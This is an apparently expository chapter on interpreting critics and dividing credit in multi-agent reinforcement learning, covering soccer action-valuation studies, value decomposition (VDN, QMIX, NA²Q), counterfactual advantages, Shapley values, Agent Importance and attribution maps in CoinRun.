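Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, applied value maps to a game with team-mates on a real pitch. Two four-legged attackers played one defender on a 10-by-8-metre field. Each robot located itself and the ball with its own sensors. Five times a second, it chose to walk, dribble, kick or stop, with eight possible directions for any movement or kick. The researchers drew maps for both the attackers and the defender to see whether the value function could give insight into how the robots cooperated and competed.

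The reward function used to train the critic includes a bonus for moving the ball forward, so values on the map that rise towards the goal partly reflect this bonus and not only the chance of scoring. Passing earns no reward, so if the critic gives a high value to a position where a team-mate could receive the ball, that value has to come from what usually happens afterwards.

As with MARLadona, the values average over a pool of earlier opponents, whereas a real match has one particular defender. The first defenders in the pool moved at random or just chased the ball.

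An agent trained in simulation can also value the actions of human players. *Evaluating Soccer Player* (2021) compares such an agent with two models built from match data. Expected possession value (EPV) estimates how a team's possession will end from the positions of the players and the ball. VAEP measures how much an action changes the probabilities of scoring and conceding soon afterwards. On average, the agent's values were about the same as those of the two models, although it had never learned from a real match.

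That average hides a large difference in how the models divide credit. For an assist followed by a goal, the other models assigned about 10% of the value to the assist and 90% to the goal, while the agent assigned 35% and 65%. The paper describes the overall agreement as proof that the agent learned realistic soccer, which goes too far because models can agree on average and still differ in how they divide credit between players.

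### Values fitted to professional matches

Reinforcement learning can also estimate values directly from recorded matches, and it can value every action of every player, including those without the ball. *Action valuation of on- and off-ball soccer players* (Nakahara, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2023) valued the actions of the attacking team's ten outfield players, using 54 matches from Japan's J1 League. The model's inputs are the positions and velocities of the ball and all 22 players, ten times a second. Each player has 14 possible actions, such as passing, shooting and moving in one of eight directions.

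The reward comes only at the end of an attack and is not discounted. It is 1 for a goal and −1 if the opponents score immediately afterwards. Otherwise, it is the EPV for the ball's final position, so an attack that ends near the goal still gets some reward. The model learns by SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), which moves Q(s, a) towards r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the player in the recording took next.

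Because the model learns from recorded next actions, its values are averages over what the players in the data did next. Suppose that after wingers cut inside from a certain position, 70% of them cross the ball and 30% shoot. Attacks with a cross have an average return of 0.02, and attacks with a shot have an average return of 0.10. The value of cutting inside is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.044. The model gives this value for every winger, although the correct value might be 0.10 for one who always shoots and 0.02 for one who always crosses.

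Nakahara and colleagues added a second training objective because many actions are rare in the data. It raises the Q-value of the action the player chose relative to the other actions in that state. They justify this by assuming that professionals choose better than at random. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the values harder to interpret. In one of their examples, a player passes to a team-mate who has more space to shoot, and the model gives the pass the highest value. Without the second objective, all the values, including the pass's, are close to zero. The high value may reflect the results of passing or just how often players pass in such positions.

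### Checking the values against results

Researchers can't replay a real match from a given position to find that position's average return, as they can with a simulated game. Nakahara and colleagues therefore concluded that they had no true values to compare their estimates with, and looked at other measures of performance instead. Among 14 players from one club, Yokohama F. Marinos, average Q-values had a strong negative rank correlation with goals scored (−0.76) and a weak negative one with experts' match ratings (−0.22). Nakahara and colleagues suggest that the model favours defenders who make many passes and contribute to goals indirectly.

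That may be true, but a positive correlation would have been just as easy to explain. *Does 3D Pose Improve Action Valuation in Football?* (Umemoto, Ide and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and proposes a more direct check. For every moment in matches held out from training, it compares the model's value for the action taken with the return at the end of that attack. The return from one attack is a very noisy measure of value, but the noise averages out over many attacks. The model with the lower average squared error is therefore closer to the true values, even though these are unknown.

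They applied this check to a model similar to Nakahara and colleagues', retrained on Champions League matches from 2022/23. They expressed the result as *skill*, which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average return and 1 for one that predicts the result of every attack exactly. No real model could get near 1, because the same position can lead to a goal in one match and a lost ball in another. They also compared the values of shots with *expected goals*, the estimated probability of scoring from a shot given its location and type.

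| Training method | Skill, on the ball | Skill, off the ball | Correlation of shot values with expected goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to Nakahara and colleagues | 0.003 | −0.057 | 0.23 |
| The same without the second objective | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.60 |
| Fitted directly to returns, with the second objective | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.64 |
| Fitted directly to returns, without it | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.61 |

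The original method's values were barely better than a constant for players on the ball and worse than a constant for players off it. Removing the objective that rewards matching the players' choices helped considerably. Umemoto and colleagues also found that the public software for this kind of model handles the ends of attacks incorrectly. With the matching objective included, the average value fell to −36 after six passes through the training data, although no return can be below −1. An analyst who looked only at which areas or actions had relatively high values might not notice that the values were impossible.

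The check covers only the actions that players took, because nobody knows how an attack would have ended if a player had run the other way. A value map or chart of alternatives consists mostly of values for actions not taken, which the check can't test. In some of the published examples, these values were far outside the possible range of returns.

### Reading alternatives on a real pitch

In human soccer, the counterpart of a value map is a chart of alternative actions. *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2025) plots the Q-values for one player moving in each of eight directions at one moment. All players' positions stay as recorded, and only the chosen player's action changes.

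The model replaces raw coordinates with tactical measurements, such as the time the nearest opponent would need to reach a player, or a score for the space the player controls. It also prevents players without the ball from choosing to pass or shoot. With both changes, the model's error in predicting players' actions fell from 2.62 to 2.11. Most of this improvement comes from ruling out impossible actions. Narrowing an even guess from all 16 actions to the nine available to a player without the ball would lower the error from 2.77 to 2.20.

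Their second measure, the temporal-difference loss, compares each prediction with the model's own next prediction. It also fell, but this doesn't show that the values are closer to real returns. In the simplest case, where all the reward comes at the end of an attack, a model that always output the same number would have no error until the last step. They also compared the Q-values with expected goals at team level and found no significant correlation. They suggest that the model may capture value that traditional statistics miss, but the result is equally consistent with a model that captures little value.

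The values in some of the charts are easy to read too much into. In one scene, a Kyoto Sanga forward is offside just before a pass, and all the forward's values are low. They rise just after the pass. The researchers had programmed the offside rule into the input by setting the space score of any offside player to zero, so this change isn't evidence that the model learned the rule. In another scene, a Real Madrid forward has a high value for running into an area where a team-mate already is. Ide and colleagues suggest that the run might confuse the defence or that the forward might be ready for a loose ball, but they don't test either explanation and acknowledge that they can't tell exactly why the value is high.

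They also drew arrows on television footage to show the best directions. The camera didn't show every player, so they placed the missing players at the centre spot before running the model. For both highlighted players, the best direction was towards the goal. This is plausible for players attacking a cross, but the model's input included a cluster of players at the centre spot who weren't actually there.

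A preference for moving towards the goal can also be uninformative. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, October 2026) compared two models on 95 J1 League matches. The first treats each player as an independent learner, as the earlier work does. When given the tactical measurements, it rated moving forward as the best action in 99.21% of situations for players without the ball, so a forward arrow from this model carries almost no information about the particular situation. In the paper's new model, the most common best direction accounts for only 17.63% of situations.

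More varied advice isn't necessarily better advice, however. A model that chose among eight directions at random would give each of them about 12.5% of the time. The new model does make its reasons easier to inspect, because it splits each Q-value into parts. It first estimates how much of each tactical reward will follow from an action, then multiplies each amount by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

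Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

Here ψ₁ is the expected future total of the first kind of reward, and w₁ is its weight. An analyst can see which kind of reward makes an action valuable and change the weights to suit a different style of play without retraining the model. But the estimates of future rewards still come from recorded matches, in which the players weren't trying to maximize reward under the new weights.

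### Whose play do the values describe?

Ide and colleagues estimate values "under observed behavior", using the actions that players took in the recordings, as SARSA does. The new model's theoretical basis is *Markov perfect equilibrium*, a situation in which every player's strategy is the best response to everyone else's, starting from any state. But they state explicitly that they don't compute an equilibrium, so the values don't assume ideal play. If professionals habitually waste a certain kind of chance, the model gives that chance a low value, even if a better team could exploit it.

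The models also don't identify individual players. Umemoto and colleagues use one network for all attacking players, with no input that identifies them. In the new model of Ide and colleagues, players are numbered within each attack, so the same number can refer to different people from match to match. Nakahara and colleagues trained their model on other clubs' attacks and then used it to value Yokohama F. Marinos players. The value of a Marinos defender's pass therefore estimates what would follow if players from those other clubs continued the attack.

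Researchers choose the reward in these models, so the learned values don't show what a player is trying to achieve. A forward whose team is leading in the last minute may take the ball to the corner flag to use up time. This action should have a low value because the attack will probably end without a goal, even though it may be exactly what the forward planned. Inferring the forward's aim would require different evidence, such as what the same player does when the score changes.

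Umemoto and colleagues' main experiment shows that signs of what a player is about to do can add very little to a value model. They gave their models the players' body positions in three dimensions. A separate model that used the positions of 29 points on the body became better at predicting what the player on the ball would do 0.2 seconds later, with clear improvements for shots, dribbles and crosses. But adding body information to the value models brought the values reliably closer to the real returns in only 3 of 50 comparisons, and made them reliably worse in 12. The researchers suggest that the end of an attack may be too many decisions away for one player's posture to make much difference.

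## How can a team's value be divided among its agents?

When a team shares one reward, a critic can accurately predict the team's return without showing which agents are responsible for it. Researchers call the problem of working this out *credit assignment*. Some methods build a division of the team's value into the critic, and others calculate one afterwards from simulations or the agents' policies. These methods can produce different results for the same team because they define an agent's share differently.

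### Sums and mixtures of utilities

Dividing the value first served a practical purpose. A Q-learning team has to find the joint action with the highest Q-value, and six agents with three actions each already have 729 joint actions. Twenty such agents have about 3.5 billion. *Value decomposition networks* (VDN) avoid this search by writing the team's action-value as a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

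Here oᵢ is everything agent i has observed so far, aᵢ is its action, and Qᵢ is its *per-agent utility*. Changing one agent's action changes only that agent's term, so the sum is largest when every agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility.

This property is the *individual-global-max* condition: the agents' individually best actions together form the joint action with the highest Q_tot. A plain sum isn't the only formula that meets it. QMIX, a method from 2018, passes the utilities through a *mixing network* f:

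Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), where ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The inequality makes the mixture *monotonic*, so raising one agent's utility never lowers the total. The mixing network also receives the state s during training, so each utility's effect on the total can vary with the state. The agents don't need the mixing network after training.

The condition relates the utilities to Q_tot, not to the true value. If Q_tot is highest for a suboptimal joint action, the agents will together choose that action.

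### Why a utility is not an expected return

During training, the algorithm compares Q_tot with a target computed from the rewards, but the individual utilities have no targets of their own. Suppose two agents' utilities are each 5 and sum to the correct Q_tot of 10. Adding 7 to agent 1's utility for every action and subtracting 7 from agent 2's changes the pair to 12 and −2. The total is still 10 and each agent's best action is the same, so nothing in training favours one pair over the other.

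Both agents receive the team's reward, so each has an expected return of 10. None of the four utilities equals 10. The −2 doesn't mean that agent 2 will lose points or that the team would be better off without it. Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022) note in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that what people often call individual value functions are more precisely utilities, since they don't strictly estimate future rewards.

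The amount transferred between the agents can depend on the time if both can see the clock, or on the ball's position if both can see the ball. In the first case, agent 1's utility could climb throughout a game in which the team's prospects never change. In the second, a value map of agent 1's utility might have a peak that a dip in agent 2's map cancels exactly. A map of Q_tot doesn't have this problem. In many teams, all agents share one network, which limits such transfers, but an equal split of 5 and 5 is still not a pair of expected returns.

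In VDN, the team value is the sum of the agents' utilities, so it determines the difference in utility between two actions of the same agent. In QMIX, it doesn't determine even that, because the mixing network could halve agent 1's utilities after the agent network had doubled them, leaving the team value unchanged. A large gap between the utilities of agent 1's best and second-best actions in QMIX therefore doesn't show that its choice matters more than agent 2's.

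### A game that a sum cannot represent

The utilities can also rank an agent's actions wrongly. In the following game, two agents each choose action 1, 2 or 3 at the same time, and the team receives the payoff. The number in brackets is the additive approximation that minimises the squared error when all nine joint actions are equally common in the data.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
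|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 8 (−6.22) | −12 (−4.89) | −12 (−4.89) |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |

Each approximation is the row's average plus the column's average, minus the average of the whole table. The first row and column average −5.33, the others average −4, and the whole table averages −4.44. The top left cell, which is the best joint action, gets −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, the lowest approximated value. If the two agents split the total equally, action 1 has a utility of −3.11 and the other actions have −1.78, so both agents avoid action 1 and the team gets 0 instead of 8.

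The ranking of an agent's actions depends partly on how its partner explored, because the agent's utility doesn't take the partner's action as input and so averages over what the partner did in the data. If the partner plays action 1 with probability q, action 1 has an average payoff of 8q − 12(1 − q), and either alternative has an average payoff of −12q. Action 1 is better on average only if q is above 3/8. In uniform data q is 1/3, just below the threshold. If both agents had played action 1 in 40% of the data, independently of each other, action 1 would have had the highest fitted utility.

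Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, derive this threshold for two robot arms that have to lift an object together. The team gets R if both arms lift, loses P if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. If each arm fails to lift with probability p, methods that choose actions by utility miss the joint lift when

R/P < (2p − 1)/(1 − p)

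With p = 0.9, the reward has to be at least eight times the penalty. p can realistically be this high early in training, when agents act at random and most of their available actions aren't lifting.

A monotonic mixture can't represent the 3-by-3 game exactly either. *QMIX* (2018) explains that such a mixture fails whenever an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Here agent 1 should play action 1 only if agent 2 does. A mixture can still come closer than the best additive fit, which has a total squared error of 455, in either of two ways. If action 1 has the lower utility for both agents, the best mixture outputs −8 whenever anyone plays 1 and 0 otherwise, with an error of 320. If action 1 has the higher utility for both, the best mixture outputs 8 for (1, 1) and −6 for everything else, with an error of 288. Two QMIX critics trained on the same data could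 therefore have similar errors but disagree about whether action 1 has the higher utility, and only the critic that ranks it higher would lead the team to the payoff of 8.

### Experiments with six agents

In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) tested how often this kind of failure occurs. They used six-agent games that last a single move, so that bootstrapping errors couldn't affect the results. They trained the networks on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random and repeated every experiment ten times. They didn't include QMIX, but one of their designs is a VDN with one utility per agent.

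The last column of the table shows how much payoff the team loses by playing the joint action that the VDN ranks highest.

| Game | Team's payoff | Joint actions VDN ranked correctly | Payoff lost, out of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 6 if all play a, 0 if only some do, 3 if none do | 726 of 729 | 3 of 6 |
| Platonia | 6 if exactly one agent sends a message, 0 otherwise | 62 of 64 | 6 of 6 |
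| Dispersion | 6 minus the size of the larger of two groups | 21 of 64 | 1.7 of 3 |
| Aloha | 2 for each clear broadcast, −1 for each that interferes | 27 of 64 | 6 of 6 |

The Climb game works like the 3-by-3 game. When an agent plays *a*, the other five almost never all play it too, so the agent's average payoff for *a* is only 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the alternatives. The exact additive fit gives −1.21 to the joint action worth 6. A VDN can therefore rank more than 99% of the joint actions correctly and still be wrong about the most important one.

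In Platonia, staying silent has the higher average payoff because someone else may send the message, so all six agents stay silent and get nothing. In Dispersion, the two choices are equally good on average, so an agent's two utilities should be equal. The payoff depends entirely on how the team splits up, but someone who looked only at the utilities might conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

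Castellini and colleagues also tried summing values for groups of agents instead of individuals. A sum over all 15 pairs ranked every joint action correctly in both Climb and Dispersion. A sum over all 20 groups of three had a lower average error in Climb than the pairs did (0.17 against 0.25), but it gave the best joint action a negative value and failed to identify it as the best. A critic's average error is therefore a poor guide to whether its highest-valued action is right. None of these sums solved Platonia. Only a network with a separate output for each joint action did, but it didn't learn Climb within the training time because it had 729 outputs to learn.

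Individual utilities worked much better in a firefighting game, in which each agent can reach two of seven houses and a second firefighter at a burning house adds less than the first. The VDN identified 700 of the 779 best joint actions. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues give sparse payoffs and tight coordination requirements as reasons for the failures in a later journal version, *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Before interpreting utilities, it helps to check whether one agent's best action depends on what another agent does. If it does, the utilities may be averages that describe no actual situation well.

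### Terms for pairs of agents

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, designed a decomposition for people to read. NA²Q (Neural Attention Additive Q-learning) adds terms for pairs of agents:

Q_tot = f₀(s) + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

The first sum runs over the agents and the second over all pairs. Each f is a *shape function*, a small network that takes one or two utilities as input and produces a contribution. The weights α, which Liu and colleagues call credits, are positive, add up to 1 and change with the situation. A reader can plot fᵢ as a curve and fᵢⱼ as a heat map. Terms for three or more agents would be more flexible but hard to plot, so the method leaves them out.

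Liu and colleagues interpret NA²Q's terms in a StarCraft II battle in which three ranged units, each controlled by one agent, fight five units that can attack only at close range. In one frame, Agent 3 has taken a random exploratory action and is moving away from its team-mates. Its contribution is lower than its team-mates', and the pair terms are close to zero. In another frame, Agent 2 is *kiting*, which means drawing enemies after it while staying out of their reach, and its contribution is high, at 1.089. Agents 1 and 3 are surrounding an enemy, and their pair term is much larger than those of the other pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that NA²Q shows which agents are contributing and which are cooperating, whereas the utilities from VDN and QMIX are hard to relate to the agents' behaviour.

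These descriptions of the frames are plausible, but the researchers don't test them independently. A direct test would restart the battle many times from the second frame, with and without Agent 2's kiting, and check whether the team's return falls by more than it does when another agent's action changes. In the paper's experiments, the team usually did worse without the credit mechanism or the pair terms, which shows that these parts help the team learn but not that their outputs measure contributions.

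The plotted curves are weaker evidence than they seem. All of them rise with the agent's utility, which Liu and colleagues describe as expected. The curves could not have fallen, because the networks use only non-negative weights to satisfy the individual-global-max condition. Ten training runs gave similar curves, with a standard deviation of 0.124. This shows some stability, although the weight restriction already makes the curves similar in direction.

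Over whole battles, most of Agent 2's contributions are negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that it concentrates on kiting and so tends to die early, after which its contribution is low. Kiting may also explain a high contribution, since a unit can be valuable until it dies. But if kiting can explain both high and negative contributions, neither result confirms that the team depends on kiting.

A similar problem affects the paper's example from Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents have different levels and must combine them to collect food. Two agents have individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03, while their pair term has 0.10, which the paper takes as a sign that they have learned to cooperate. But the average credit is 0.10 in a team of four, which has ten terms, and 0.17 in a team of three, which has six. The pair's credit is therefore high only in comparison with the two agents'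 own credits.

NA²Q's terms are also hard to interpret because their inputs are utilities, whose levels are partly arbitrary. In any one situation, the total also doesn't determine how much of the value belongs to a pair of agents. An effect that depends only on Q₁ can appear in f₁ or in f₁₂ without changing Q_tot.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Instead of dividing a value into parts, a method can ask how much difference an agent's action made. *Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients* (COMA) do this with a centralised critic that estimates Q for every joint action. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i. The agent's *counterfactual advantage* is

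Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | oᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

The second term averages the value over every action b that agent i could have chosen, weighting each by the probability πᵢ of choosing it and keeping the co-players' actions fixed. This average doesn't depend on the action agent i actually took, so subtracting it never changes which of agent i's actions has the highest value.

Suppose both agents in the 3-by-3 game choose at random. If agent 2 plays 1, agent 1's average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, so action 1 gives agent 1 an advantage of 8 + 5.33 = 13.33. If agent 2 plays 2, agent 1's average payoff is −4, so the same action has an advantage of −12 + 4 = −8. Unlike the utilities, these advantages show that action 1 is good for agent 1 when agent 2 also plays 1 and bad otherwise.

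This doesn't guarantee that the team learns to play it. Averaged over agent 2's three actions, agent 1's advantage is −0.89 for action 1 and 0.44 for each alternative. Training would make action 1 less likely on average, even though the critic is perfectly accurate. The advantages also aren't shares of the payoff. When both agents play action 1, each has an advantage of 13.33, but the team receives 8.

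COMA's critic has to learn a value for joint actions, which Kim and colleagues describe as a limitation in large teams. Their method instead predicts future totals of learned features and uses a mask to separate the features that concern each agent from the rest. They train the mask to make each agent's utility depend strongly on its own behaviour and weakly on other agents' behaviour. This can help training, but an interpreter shouldn't take the resulting separation as a discovery about the game, because the training objective rewards it directly.

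### Shapley values

Shapley values do produce shares that add up to the total. They require a number v(S) for every possible group S of agents, which represents what that group could achieve without the others. Agent i's credit is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i, |S| is the size of the group, and n is the number of agents. An equivalent way to calculate it is to let the agents join the team one at a time, record how much v rises when agent i joins, and average over every order of joining.

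Two agents can join a team in only two orders. Suppose agent 1 alone achieves 2, agent 2 alone achieves 0, both together achieve 8, and an empty team achieves 0.

| Order of joining | Rise when agent 1 joins | Rise when agent 2 joins |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent 2, then agent 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 |

The credits add up to 8, the team's total. The formula also gives equal credit to agents that make the same difference to every group, and none to an agent that never makes a difference. It is the only formula that has these properties and is additive across games. The credits depend on how someone chooses to measure the numbers v(S), as well as on the agents.

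### What it means for an agent to be absent

To find v(2), an experimenter needs to know how agent 2 does without agent 1, but most simulators can't remove an agent during a game. The usual solution is a stand-in. Suppose the first experimenter makes agent 1 stand still, and it happens to be standing in a doorway that agent 2 needs, so v(2) = 0. Another experimenter makes agent 1 move at random. It soon leaves the doorway, and agent 2 achieves 4. If the other numbers stay the same, the credits become

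φ₁ = ½ · 2 + ½ · (8 − 4) = 3

φ₂ = ½ · 4 + ½ · (8 − 2) = 5

The agents and their normal play are identical in both cases, but the larger share has moved from agent 1 to agent 2.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, describe three ways to simulate an agent's absence that Heuillet and colleagues had compared in earlier work. The agent can do nothing, act at random, or copy the action of a randomly chosen agent in the group. Doing nothing came closest to the true Shapley values in those experiments, but it isn't necessarily the right choice for every task. For example, a motionless goalkeeper still blocks some shots, so using one as the baseline measures what the goalkeeper's movements add but misses part of what its presence adds.

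COMA uses another kind of stand-in, an average over the agent's own policy. This keeps the agent's usual behavior and leaves out only its current choice. The comparison is sensible for judging one decision, but it can't show how much the team needs the agent, because an agent that always takes the same excellent action has an advantage of zero.

The experimenter also has to decide how long the agent is absent and whether its team-mates can adapt. Team-mates that trained only in full teams may play badly around a motionless player, so the drop in team performance partly reflects their lack of practice. Retraining them without the agent would measure how replaceable it is. Using a critic to estimate v(S) avoids simulating the games, but states with a missing or motionless agent are likely to fall outside the critic's training distribution, where its output may be unreliable.

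### Agent Importance

Mahjoub and colleagues propose a cheaper measure. Calculating Shapley values exactly for n agents requires results for 2ⁿ groups, which is more than a million for 20 agents. *Agent Importance* compares the full team only with teams in which one agent does nothing:

Importance of agent i = average over T steps of [ r(t) − r₋ᵢ(t) ]

Here r(t) is the team's reward at step t, and r₋ᵢ(t) is the reward it would have received if agent i had done nothing at that step. To compute r₋ᵢ(t), the program makes a copy of the environment for each agent, replaces that agent's action with doing nothing, and advances the copy by one step. The real game continues with the original actions, so every comparison starts from a state the team actually reached.

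The researchers tested the measure in Level-Based Foraging and in a simulated warehouse where robots deliver shelves. Both simulators can output each agent's individual reward, which the agents never see. For a four-agent VDN team in each environment, the correlations among Agent Importance, Shapley values and individual rewards ranged from about 0.98 to 1.00.

These strong correlations may overstate how well the measures agree about dividing credit. They are calculated separately for each agent, so they probably compare evaluations from different stages of training. All three measures should rise as an agent learns to collect rewards, and this alone would produce a correlation. Mahjoub and colleagues also checked whether the measures ranked the agents in the same order as their individual rewards, which is closer to testing who contributed more. Agent Importance usually did, though less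 consistently than the Shapley values. It also ranked the agents as expected in a version of foraging where their levels were fixed at 1, 2 and 3.

Agent Importance is much faster to compute than Shapley values. With 20 agents, calculating Shapley values took about two hours for one step of the game. Agent Importance needs only one extra simulated step per agent, although its copies of the environment can use a lot of memory.

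The measure counts only immediate reward. If a warehouse robot carries a shelf for 30 steps and delivers it on the last, doing nothing instead would not reduce the team's immediate reward during the first 29 steps, so the robot gets all its credit at the delivery. A soccer player who makes a decisive pass would get no credit for it, because the reward comes later, when a teammate scores. The credits also don't have to add up to the team's reward. If two agents must both act to earn a reward of 1, the team loses the full reward if either does nothing, so each gets a credit of 1. Both test environments mostly reward the agents directly involved in a collection or delivery, so they suit a one-step measure better than soccer would.

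The researchers also used Agent Importance to explain why one learning algorithm, MAA2C, beats another, MAPPO, in foraging. By the end of training, the MAA2C agents' scores were closer together, and the researchers suggest that this more equal cooperation explains the better result. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper from largely the same team, offers another explanation for the same task. MAPPO limits how much a policy can change in each update, and the paper suggests that MAPPO's sensitivity to this limit led the agents to settle early on a poor strategy. Both explanations could be true, since learning a poor strategy could make the agents' contributions unequal. However, both rest on measurements from a single training run, and neither paper tests its explanation by changing the supposed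 cause, for example by retraining MAPPO with a different limit.

### Credit from changes in other agents' policies

In 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues introduced *Intended Cooperation Values* (ICVs), which measure how an agent's action changes what its co-players are likely to do next. Computing them requires neither rewards nor a critic.

The method carries out the agents' simultaneous actions one at a time, in a random order. After agent i's action, it evaluates the policies of the agents whose actions are still to come and compares them with their policies just before. One version measures how certain each of these agents is about its next action:

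certainty of agent j = log(number of actions) − entropy of its policy

*Entropy* is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action has probability 1. An agent's certainty is the maximum entropy minus its current entropy. Suppose a team-mate chooses each of four moves with probability 0.25, so its certainty is 0. Agent 1 then opens a door, and the team-mate's policy changes to 0.85 for going through it and 0.05 for each other move. Using natural logarithms, the team-mate's certainty is now 1.39 − 0.59 = 0.80, and agent 1 receives this increase as credit. A second version rewards actions that make the agents' policies more similar, by checking what each would do in the other's position.

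The method also uses its own definition of absence, comparing the situation after agent i's action with the one just before it, when the agent is still in its old position. In a game where actions only move the agents, this is the same as making the agent do nothing for one step.

Selmonaj and colleagues tested whether certainty could substitute for value. They repeated the calculation with the critic's output instead of certainty and compared the results in three environments.

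The two measures agreed well in a foraging game in which the agents had to surround the same apple and then load it together. In one example, an agent's move to the cell below an apple made it clearer where the others should go, and both their certainty and their critics' values rose. Over 500 episodes, both measures generally gave agents positive credit.

The match was worse in a game of tag. When predators approached, the prey became more certain about what to do, presumably because they had to run, but their values were low. High certainty can mean that an agent has one excellent option or that it has only one way to escape. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may signal both positive and negative contributions.

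The third environment was simulated football with a strong existing team called TiZero. In one match, the critic's values fell when the opponents scored. Shortly before TiZero scored, its players' actions raised the certainty of the team-mate with the ball, while the opponents' actions lowered that player's certainty and value. Over 50 matches, however, neither team-mates nor opponents had a noticeable average effect on the value or certainty of the player with the ball. The researchers interpret this as a sign that this player copes well with disturbances, but large positive and negative effects may instead have cancelled out. The researchers say that the policy measures don't strictly match the value measure in football, though they may still be informative.

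Even a close match would show only that the policies agree with the critic that helped train them, and both could be wrong. Comparing ICVs with the returns from repeated simulations would be a more independent test. The name also implies intent, but ICVs measure only how an action changes team-mates' policies, which can happen whether or not the agent intended it.

The method also has practical limits. In games where everyone moves at once, it has to construct intermediate states in which only some players have moved. These states may never occur in play, and the policies may respond to them in unusual ways. Selmonaj and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the full state. If a team-mate can't see an action, its policy may not change, in which case the agent that took the action receives no credit, however useful it was.

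## What can be read from inside a critic?

*Attribution* methods divide a critic's output among its inputs or activations, just as a team's value can be divided among its agents. *Activations* are the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. Researchers can also use them to test whether a network represents a concept that people recognise, or they can search for inputs that produce a particular output. They have tried these methods mostly on agents that play alone and on a chess network that plays both sides, so the evidence about critics of whole teams is largely indirect.

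### Attribution maps

For a critic that sees images, the simplest attribution method is a *perturbation map*.

1. Run the critic on an image of the game and record the value.
2. Blur a small patch of the image and run the critic again.
3. Write down how much the value changed at the location of that patch.
4. Repeat this for patches all over the image and colour each location by the size of the change.

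If blurring the ball lowers the critic's value estimate from 20 to 12, the ball's location gets a score of 8 on the map. Measuring how blurring changes the policy's action scores produces a separate map, which may highlight different objects. Unlike a sweep, which moves a player to another possible position, blurring produces images that usually can't occur in the game and that the critic never trained on.

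A *gradient map* uses calculus instead of blurring to show how quickly the output would change if each input changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes this for every input. However, the map misses inputs that affect the output only when they change by a larger amount. In the corridor game, suppose agent 1 is on cell 3 and agent 2 is on cell 4, so agent 2 has further to go. Moving agent 1 slightly doesn't change the value, 0.729, so a gradient map gives agent 1's position no importance. But moving agent 1 back to cell 1 would lower the value to 0.656.

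*Integrated gradients* reduce this problem. The method moves all the inputs together from a baseline, often zero, to their actual values, and adds up each input's effect along the way. These effects sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Suppose a unit raises the value by 10 as its activation goes from 0 to 1, and has no further effect above 1. At an activation of 2 its gradient is zero, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attribute the full 10 to it. The result depends on the baseline, much as an agent's Shapley value depends on what replaces the absent agent.

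### Objects in CoinRun

The CoinRun study applied integrated gradients to the value output of an agent that plays alone. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new layout for each level. The researchers used PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, to train one network with both a policy output and a value output. The coin is the only reward, so the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for delay.

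The researchers attributed the value to the activations of a middle layer rather than to pixels. This layer has 32 channels that respond to different patterns in the image. The researchers condensed the attributions into a few directions, each a weighted combination of channels, and looked at the pieces of game images that activated each direction most. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and a third to enemies moving left. A fourth responded to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the agent.

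This helped explain some odd values. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

The researchers then tested their labels by editing the network. If a is a layer's activations at one location and v is the direction for buzzsaws, the edit replaces a with

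a − v(v · a)/|v|²

which removes the part of a that lies along v and keeps the rest. They built this into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
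| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
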